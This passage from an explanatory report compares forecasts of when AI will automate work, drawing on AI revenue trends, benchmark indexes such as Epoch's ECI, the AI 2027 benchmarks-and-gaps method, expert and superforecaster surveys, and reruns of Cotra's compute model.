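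Growth has slowed since the spring, however. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Even 47 percent a quarter compounds to 4.6-fold a year, which would still be enough for the 2031 date. OpenAI's slowdown is more worrying. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in two months and quarterly performance nearly 20 percent below internal projections. At 4.1-fold a year, revenue would have risen more than 25 percent in those two months.

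A short burst of revenue growth may mean little. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. If growth continued at the rate of those five months, Anthropic alone would be earning $100 trillion a year by spring 2028.

A year of growth is a steadier basis, so the next table starts from the latest quarter but takes the first doubling time from the past year. That doubling time is just under 12 months for NVIDIA and just under five months for OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

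| Revenue series | Exponential to $20 trillion | Exponential to $100 trillion | Erdil's slowing curve to $20 trillion | Erdil's slowing curve to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2032 | 2034 | 2040 | 2061 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2029 | 2030 | 2039 | 2057 |

Switching between the two series moves the date by one to four years, while switching from the exponential to the slowing curve moves it by 8 to 27 years. Raising the threshold barely changes the date on the exponential but adds about two decades on the slowing curve. Most of the disagreement among revenue forecasts therefore comes from how sharply forecasters expect growth to slow.

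### Can revenue grow faster than the supply of chips?

Erdil expects slower growth partly because AI needs a lot of computing power for each dollar it earns. In 2025 the world had AI computing power equivalent to a few million NVIDIA H100 chips, and the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year for each. That is close to world output per person. Revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though AI had become much more capable. If it never rises, the industry will need the equivalent of 2 billion H100s to earn $20 trillion a year.

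He also expects AI to lose much of its cost advantage as it takes on more human work. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He concludes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now.

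He suggests that a natural point for AI to overtake human work is when the world's AI systems do more computing than all human brains. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 8 billion brains do about 8 × 10²⁴. All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could do 4 × 10²¹, 2,000 times less. He calculates that if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years.

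That is more than ten times what the brains do, so the same reasoning allows a much earlier date. If the computing power of installed chips doubled every year, it would exceed that of the brains in 11 years. Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's forecast also applies here, because AI may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same work.

Anthropic's accounts are evidence against the assumption that revenue per unit of computing will stay flat. Financial Express reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its computing costs grew far more slowly. Its operating loss fell from 184 percent of revenue to 4 percent. This trend partly reversed in the third quarter, when an extra $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts lowered Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing, The Standard reports. These figures measure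 the cost of computing rather than the number of chips, so they test Erdil's claim only indirectly.

### Will AI slow down as the internet did?

The main objection to all exponential revenue forecasts is that fast-growing industries have slowed in the past. Erdil gives the example of internet companies, whose combined revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling every year on average. Extending that trend in 2000 would have put their revenue above $100 trillion in 2007. In 2025 it was still below $10 trillion, and after inflation it had doubled at most twice since 2000. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

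People who expect AI to be different reply that the product keeps improving. Most companies sell the same product to more customers until the market is full, but AI developers keep releasing models that can do work earlier models couldn't. This expands the market, which could in principle grow to include all paid work.

Some evidence suggests that revenue responds to model quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's weaker third quarter to customers' dislike of several recent Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. He thought Anthropic's growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. But a customer who switches from Anthropic to OpenAI adds nothing to the industry's revenue, so such switching can't show that better models bring in new spending, which the reply depends on.

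Much of Anthropic's recent growth has come from new large customers. The Standard reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. That share can't double, so further growth there has to come from selling much more to each company.

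Faster AI research could make the models improve quickly enough for that, but Erdil gave only about a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would, within a decade, run ten times as fast for several months without a large increase in chips.

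## What can benchmark scores date on their own?

AI revenue depends partly on how capable the models are, which benchmarks try to measure directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A forecaster who extends the trend in its scores can estimate when AI will master those tasks. To date anything else, such as the automation of a job, the forecaster also needs to know what AI would score when it could first do that job, which no benchmark provides.

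### Why a single test runs out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning the best scores were too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart. The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems.

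Astra's result in mathematics did not put it far ahead in general. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives it 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), two points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of the company's own research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If a forecaster in 2025 had chosen a near-perfect Tier 4 score as the threshold for automating AI research, AI would have reached that score without having automated the research.

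A benchmark score can't keep rising at a steady rate. It stays near zero while the tasks are too hard, climbs quickly once models can do some of them, and flattens as it nears 100 percent, or sooner if the answer key contains mistakes. Further progress is then hard to see. On a 43-problem test, a model that can solve 99 percent of such problems will often get the same score as one that can solve 99.99 percent.

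### Joining many tests into one scale

Epoch's index gets round saturation by combining tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that every result depends on three numbers:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))*

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how fast the score rises as ability increases. Ho and colleagues estimated all three from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer to find the values that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

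This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test, a new model scores 50 percent on a hard one, and a third model scores 90 percent on the easy test and 10 percent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1 per point, the third model's ability is 22 points above the easy test's difficulty and 22 points below the hard test's. The new model is therefore 44 points ahead of the old one.

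Slopes differ a good deal between tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model has to gain about 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. If the best models gain 15 points a year, that takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and 28 months on WeirdML. A new test's slope and difficulty are hard to estimate while every model still scores near zero on it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

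The scale has no natural zero, since adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test, but an IQ of 100 is the average for people, while the ECI's two fixed points are AI models. No ECI score corresponds to human level, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends using them only to compare models.

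### What the index still takes from its tests

The index has no maximum score, but it depends on tests that do. Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10 and 90 percent. If AI saturated every test in the collection, Epoch could not score the next model. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked how the method would adapt once current tests were saturated. Epoch has to keep finding harder tests while some existing ones still separate the best models.

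The choice of tests also affects the results. In October 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, which is separate from Epoch's, so that 60 percent of the weight fell on tests with private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open model, one that anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The open model had not yet been released. The new version also gave more weight to practical work by AI agents, so hidden answers may explain only part of the change. But Epoch AI has also seen signs that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to do well on benchmarks.

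A single score also leaves out differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from their ability scores on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. For a milestone such as the automation of coding, Epoch's software engineering index may be a better guide than its general one. Astra's scores on the two indexes differ by only two points, or less than two months of progress.

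### How fast the index has risen

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a nearly constant 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. The AI Futures Project uses a current rate of 15 points a year.

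Ho and colleagues measured a rise of 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 ECI points. They noted that a forecaster who had extended the line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores, because reasoning models were about to arrive. The trend shows how fast scores have risen but not why, so extending it can't predict that kind of change.

The newest score may be another such change. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above what the trend before Astra predicted. Epoch's line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range of about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range and five months ahead of the line. However, Epoch has replaced its fitting method since it drew that line (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so the old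 and new scores may not match exactly. One model is also weak evidence of a faster trend. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting a sudden acceleration gave a false alarm 38 percent of the time.

If the line continues, the best model will pass 200 in early 2029, but the index doesn't show what a model with that score could do.

### How AI 2027 got from a benchmark to a job

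Lifland and Jurkovic used a method they called benchmarks-and-gaps to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive for AI 2027. They forecast when AI would saturate one test, then added time for everything the test left out.

The test was RE-Bench, a set of tasks that resemble the work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing code to train a model. People who spent eight hours on a task had a median score of 0.66. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when software picked the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5, which they thought was about the level of the best person on each task. They fitted an S-curve to the record scores, with a ceiling of around 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Raising or lowering the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year.

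An AI that saturated RE-Bench would still be a long way from replacing an engineer. The benchmark's tasks are fairly short, have clear scores, and don't require knowledge of a large existing codebase. Lifland and Jurkovic listed the remaining gaps as a series of milestones, each harder than the one before, and estimated how many months each would take at 2024's pace of progress.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland's median, in months |
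|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish software projects that take a person about a month | 18 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in programs of more than 500,000 lines | 3 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 |
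| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 |
| Other gaps | Anything missing from the list | 5.5 |

Lifland's medians add up to about three and a half years, which, counted from the middle of 2026, gives the start of 2030. But the method also assumes that AI will speed up research along the way, and his published median was 2028. After he revised the method in May 2025, the median was 2030, with an 80 percent range from 2026 to 2095.

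The benchmark accounts for only the first year or so of the wait, and the gaps account for the rest. Lifland and Jurkovic had good data for just two gaps, the one in time horizon and the one in cost and speed. They say they estimated the others much less rigorously, and those add up to 17.6 months, or about 40 percent of the total.

Critics of the method object that people are bad at judging what a task requires and discover new gaps each time AI crosses the known ones. Some people once thought, for example, that playing chess well would require general intelligence. Defenders reply that RE-Bench consists of work AI engineers actually do, whereas solving earlier benchmarks was more obviously far from doing a whole job. Critics also point out that the list of gaps doesn't include coming up with new ideas, though an AI may not need many to replace a coder.

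The last row of the table allows 5.5 months for gaps that nobody had thought of, but the benchmark can't show whether that is enough. If the unlisted gaps were as large as all the listed ones combined, closing them would take 37 months at the 2024 pace. That would add more than two and a half years to the forecast, not counting any speedup from AI. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect later dates and a wider range, but it doesn't establish how much later.

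### Converting one variable into another

Forecasters can also borrow a threshold from a different variable. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons and found that each extra unit of ability multiplied the horizon by roughly the same factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Individual benchmarks usually predicted the horizon less well, with a median R² of 0.62 among those with enough data. Ho and colleagues' formula implies that the horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points, while Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the index's launch is about 5.

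The AI Futures Project's fit adds revenue to the linked variables. The table shows roughly how much each variable changes in a year while recent trends continue.

| Variable | Change in one year | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | About 15 points | Not applicable |
| Time horizon | Three doublings, at four months each | 5 |
| Leading AI company's revenue | Tenfold, or 3.3 doublings | 4.5 |
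| Coding uplift minus one, using Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months | 2.4 doublings | 6.3 |

With these rates, a forecaster can express any threshold in index points. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECI of 155 in February 2026. Its time horizon would have to double 7.4 times to reach one work-year, which adds 37 points and puts the threshold at about 192. At 15 points a year, AI would reach that level in July 2028, the same date as the earlier forecast from task length. Ho and colleagues' straight line, drawn in late 2025, reaches it in October 2028.

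Revenue can be converted to ECI points in the same way. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when the best ECI at mid-quarter was about 162. Erdil's threshold of $20 trillion a year is almost 300 times as much, which again corresponds to a gain of about 37 points, so the threshold is at an ECI of about 199. The two forecasts differ by half a year because their thresholds are about seven points apart.

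The dates would move further apart if only revenue growth slowed, as the AI Futures Project expects. At fivefold growth a year, revenue reaches $20 trillion a year later than at tenfold growth, even if the index rises as before. If slower growth in computing power also slowed the index, and the relationships between the variables held, the time horizon and revenue would grow more slowly too. Every date would then be later, but forecasters who used different variables would still agree.

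The conversions are also rough. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, but METR estimates their horizons at 3.6 and 5.3 hours. Its margins of error are wide enough to cover the difference. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.7 times while the index rose by 29 points, which is one doubling for every 3.7 points. Using 3.7 instead of 5 would move the work-year forecast about seven months earlier. Two quantities that both rise steadily will be closely correlated even if neither depends on the other, so the good fit among past models is weak evidence that the conversion will hold for models that score 30 or 40 points higher.

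### Testing AI on whole projects

A forecaster has less to guess when the benchmark is closer to the job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole paid remote-work projects. Unlike a score of 166 on the ECI, the share of these projects that AI can complete means something outside the test, so a forecaster could reasonably set a threshold of, for example, 90 percent. This partly answers Erdil's complaint that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work.

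FrontierCode 2.0 does something similar for programming. According to ITHome, its 132 tasks come from real open-source projects, and a change counts as a success only if the project's maintainers would accept it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 25.5 percent in October 2026. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, it led all models with 67 percent. The tasks differ, so stricter judging may not explain the whole gap. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated only the higher score would think AI was much closer to automating programming than one who extrapolated only the lower score.

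Scores on these benchmarks still follow an S-curve, so as with other benchmarks, the forecast date depends on the curve's slope. If the best models gain 15 index points a year, the top score rises from 25 to 90 percent in about 13 months on a curve as steep as ARC-AGI's, and in 33 months on one as shallow as WeirdML's. Even after a perfect score, a forecaster would still have to estimate the gap between completing freelance projects and doing a whole job, which includes work that nobody would hand to a freelancer as a separate project, such as deciding which projects are worth doing.

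## How much of the disagreement is about which event is being dated?

Forecasters date different events, such as AI finishing freelance projects, replacing a company's programmers or raising world growth to 30 percent a year, and they tend to choose the one their variable measures best. People who extend METR's time horizons usually date the automation of coding, Erdil used revenue to date the automation of remote work, and people who use growth models date the start of much faster growth. Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 for an Automated Coder and Erdil's forecast of 2045 for the automation of remote work could therefore both be right.

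Part of the spread in dates therefore comes from forecasts dating different events rather than from disagreement. The best way to estimate how much would be to look at groups that have dated several events.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered the same question about every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and read off the year when the average reached 50 percent. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts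 of AI timelines?* (2024) that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement, so the exact years depend partly on the statistical methods chosen.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two events ought to be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the forecasts surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They assigned many of the questions at random, so the gap probably isn't just due to the two groups holding different views. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the first survey, had already reported much later dates for the full automation of labour.

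The questions before the one about occupations may have influenced the answers to it by drawing attention to the hardest cases. Respondents first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues had told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some may have thought about adoption anyway.

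Wording also affects forecasts of the same event. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of each milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, respondents who gave years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

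By contrast, a much easier milestone barely changed the forecast date. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would beat the median worker at only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. The 50 percent date was 2060, within a year of the 2016 and 2022 surveys' dates for every task. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different respondents, but it suggests that respondents pay limited attention to the exact definition. The 69-year gap is better evidence of how strongly a question's form affects the answer than of how much time will separate the two events.

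The 2023 respondents also estimated how far their own fields had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in them. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median wait of 19 years. This is much closer to their 24-year estimate for every task than to their 93-year estimate for every occupation, so at least one simple extrapolation supports the earlier date.

### Superforecasters on AGI and growth

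The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, gave participants more reason to think carefully. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes how 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts about the near future, and 89 experts on AI and other possible causes of catastrophe took part. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote up their reasons. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive reasoning. Afterwards, 78 of the superforecasters and about 60 of the experts answered a follow-up survey with no rewards or discussion.

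| Event | Stage | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | Tournament | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2100 | Tournament | 74.8% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 | Follow-up survey | 13% | 25% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | Follow-up survey | 3.75% | 16% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2100 | Follow-up survey | 3% | 10% |

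In the follow-up survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that caused a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters thought AGI in this sense was more than three times as likely by 2070 as growth above 15 percent. So forecasts of AGI and of fast growth can differ greatly even when the forecasters agree.

But these answers also show how unreliable such comparisons are. Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' tournament answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42 percent chance that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI by 2070, about three times the 13 percent they gave for AGI itself. Only about 30 of them answered the Bostrom question, which may explain some of the difference. In the growth forecasts, both groups gave a lower probability by 2100 than by 2070, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The same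 78 superforecasters answered both growth questions, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

In the tournament, superforecasters also estimated when an "advanced AI" would be able to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a person and learning an Atari game within 100 hours of play. Their median estimate was 2060. Most of them didn't expect AI to replace human labour even by 2070, so they evidently thought passing the tests would be much easier.

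### Several milestones in 2026

Newer forecasts give earlier dates, but these still differ by milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its standing expert panel from April and May. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the person's cost.

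The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median on the same assumption was 2047. If we include the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees this century, the experts' overall probability doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2057.

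The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. Both groups therefore put about two decades between this milestone on METR's trend and AGI. The milestone may arrive much sooner than they expected. In May, METR measured an 80 percent time horizon of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If that horizon doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours before the end of 2026. The experts would then have to decide whether to bring their AGI date forward by the same amount or accept a longer gap.

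Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a single system to do tasks a typical college graduate can do, such as solving SAT math problems from a picture and exploring every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to The Decoder. The harder one includes a two-hour conversation test with text, images and audio, according to a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. At one point in 2026, the median dates were September 2027 for the easier question and November 2030 for the harder one. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting sites need criteria that someone can check, which probably makes their dates earlier than those for broader ideas of AGI.

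### When the gap is itself a forecast

The expected gap between two milestones often depends on beliefs about what will happen in the world, so definitions don't explain the whole difference between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Two forecasters who agree on the definition and date of AGI can still expect fast economic growth decades apart if one expects AI to spread like electricity and the other like ChatGPT.

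The tournament's follow-up survey gives a rough measure of how much people disagree about this gap. If growth above 15 percent requires AGI, the superforecasters' answers imply about a 29 percent chance of such growth by 2070 given AGI by then (3.75 ÷ 13), while the experts' answers imply 64 percent (16 ÷ 25). The experts thought fast growth was about four times as likely overall, because they considered AGI 1.9 times as likely and their answers imply that fast growth was 2.2 times as likely given AGI. Dividing medians is only approximate, but beliefs about the gap seem to matter at least as much as beliefs about AGI's arrival. This fits the later finding by Karger and colleagues that experts disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy.

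The gap between two forecast dates can also change while the definitions stay fixed. In early 2025, the median forecast for the easier milestone in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027, and the median for the harder one was July 2032. In the 2026 figures, the easier date was less than two months earlier and the harder one was 21 months earlier, which shrank the gap from 57 months to 38. Forecasters had changed their view of takeoff speed and now expected faster progress after the first milestone.

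Some forecasters who expect fast AI progress still expect only moderate economic growth. The median forecast on Metaculus, from only 35 people, is 7.4 percent annual world growth five years after AGI. That is about twice the recent rate but only a quarter of the 30 percent usually used as the threshold for explosive growth. A growth model that never reaches 30 percent can therefore be compatible with an early date for AGI.

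The AI Futures Project forecasts the gap between the Automated Coder and a later milestone, an AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, gave each of his simulations a maximum gap of two, five or ten years or no maximum, with equal probability, so the gap is at most five years in at least half of them. He chose these limits because AI's help with designing and making chips, which the group's model leaves out, would make long gaps less likely. In a quarter of the simulations he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for steps that the model might be missing. All of the group's dates now assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown could delay both milestones without proving the forecast wrong.

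### Disagreement about the same event

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Hadshar notes that the tournament's definition of advanced AI was stricter than Metaculus's easier milestone and looser than its harder one. When the tournament closed in October 2022, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for the easier milestone and 2040 for the harder one. If the superforecasters had agreed with Metaculus, their date should have fallen between those two, but it was 2060. The choice of milestone therefore can't explain at least 20 years of the difference.

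Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured disagreement among experts who were all asked the same questions. They found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave about 81 percent or more, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

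How much of the 17-year difference between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts comes from their different milestones depends on whose estimate of the time between those milestones one uses. If an AI that matches top experts arrives five years after Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date for the Automated Coder, it arrives in mid-2033. Such an AI could presumably do nearly all remote work, which is Erdil's milestone, so the different milestones would explain about five of the 17 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect about 20 years to pass between eight-hour software tasks and AGI. If the Automated Coder mostly needs the ability to do long software tasks, it probably falls early in that period, and the different milestones could explain nearly all of the 17 years. But anyone who accepts this explanation disagrees with the AI Futures Project about how fast AI will improve once it has automated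 coding.

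## How far do dates move when the variable stays the same?

Kokotajlo and Erdil chose different variables and different milestones, so the gap between their dates can't show how much the choice of variable matters. A cleaner comparison keeps the variable and milestone fixed and changes only the model's parameters or structure. Forecasters have done this several times, and the dates moved by five to 40 years.

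| Variable | What changed | Dates | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Superforecasters' estimates of spending, chip prices and algorithms replaced Cotra's | 2050 to about 2090 | 40 years |
| Training compute | Davidson's model received newer growth rates and a lower threshold | 2040 to about 2030 | 10 years |
| Benchmark scores, plus gaps | Three sets of forecasters made their own estimates | 2027, 2028 and 2032 | 5 years |
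| Time horizon | The AI Futures Project rebuilt the model behind AI 2027 | January 2027 to December 2031 | 5 years |
| Time horizon | Only the number that sets whether each doubling gets easier | 2028 to 2049 | 21 years |

People often rerun a model because they suspect its answer is wrong, so the shifts in these cases may be larger than a typical change of parameters would produce.

### Superforecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

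In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters predicted several quantities that Cotra had also estimated. Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's estimates of how much compute a transformative AI would need, because the tournament had no question about that.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
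| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' numbers, the median moves from 2050 to about 2090. The chance that a developer can afford a transformative model by 2050 falls from 46 to 20 percent. Hadshar also tried the most aggressive and most cautious values consistent with the uncertainty in the superforecasters' medians. The aggressive values gave about 2065, and the cautious ones gave some time after 2100.

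Growth in spending has the largest effect, followed by the price of hardware. At the superforecasters' pace, the largest training run of 2040 would cost about $130 million, whereas Cotra expected about $100 billion. Many of the superforecasters started from what training runs cost at the time and applied a modest multiple, while Cotra asked how much a large company could afford if it expected to build a transformative model.

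The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this did little to offset their other estimates, probably in part because her model caps the total gain from algorithms. At the superforecasters' pace, algorithms reach even her highest cap, a 100,000-fold gain, in about 27 years. After that, further progress can come only from cheaper chips and bigger budgets.

Some of the 40-year shift comes from differences between the questions. The tournament's questions were about retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. They were also about image-recognition algorithms, where she expected faster progress than on a transformative task. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

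AI companies soon exceeded the superforecasters' spending forecast, which implied that the largest training run would cost about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which it released in 2025. The 2090 date is therefore no longer a credible forecast, though it still shows how sensitive Cotra's model is to spending.

Even with these inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance by 2070. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13 percent chance by that year, so they must have doubted something else in Cotra's approach, such as her compute requirements or the assumption that enough compute would bring the capability. Hadshar doubts they would have accepted the model's assumptions.

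### Why was Cotra's date so late?

Most forecasters now think Cotra's forecast of 2050 was too late. Writing in Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander mainly blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200 percent. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close to what happened. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Measured in doublings, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference.

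In the earlier worked example, the medium-horizon model becomes affordable in 2042. If algorithms instead improve threefold each year from 2020, the date moves to 2032, or to 2035 if Cotra's highest cap on algorithmic gains still applies.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and she relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. That paper's halving time of 16 months equals progress of only 68 percent a year, so her cautious assumption of even slower progress explains less than a third of the error. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image test was easy.

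The model also understated the uncertainty in its forecast. It assigned a probability below 10 percent to a date as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for treating core quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values instead of ranges. Using ranges would have raised the probability it gave to early dates.

Alexander judged one forecast against others, since transformative AI has not arrived. Some readers thought he was too kind to the method. One pointed out that much recent progress has come from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model left out. GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. On this view, the kind of shift that Yudkowsky had expected did happen,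 and the error was in the model's structure.

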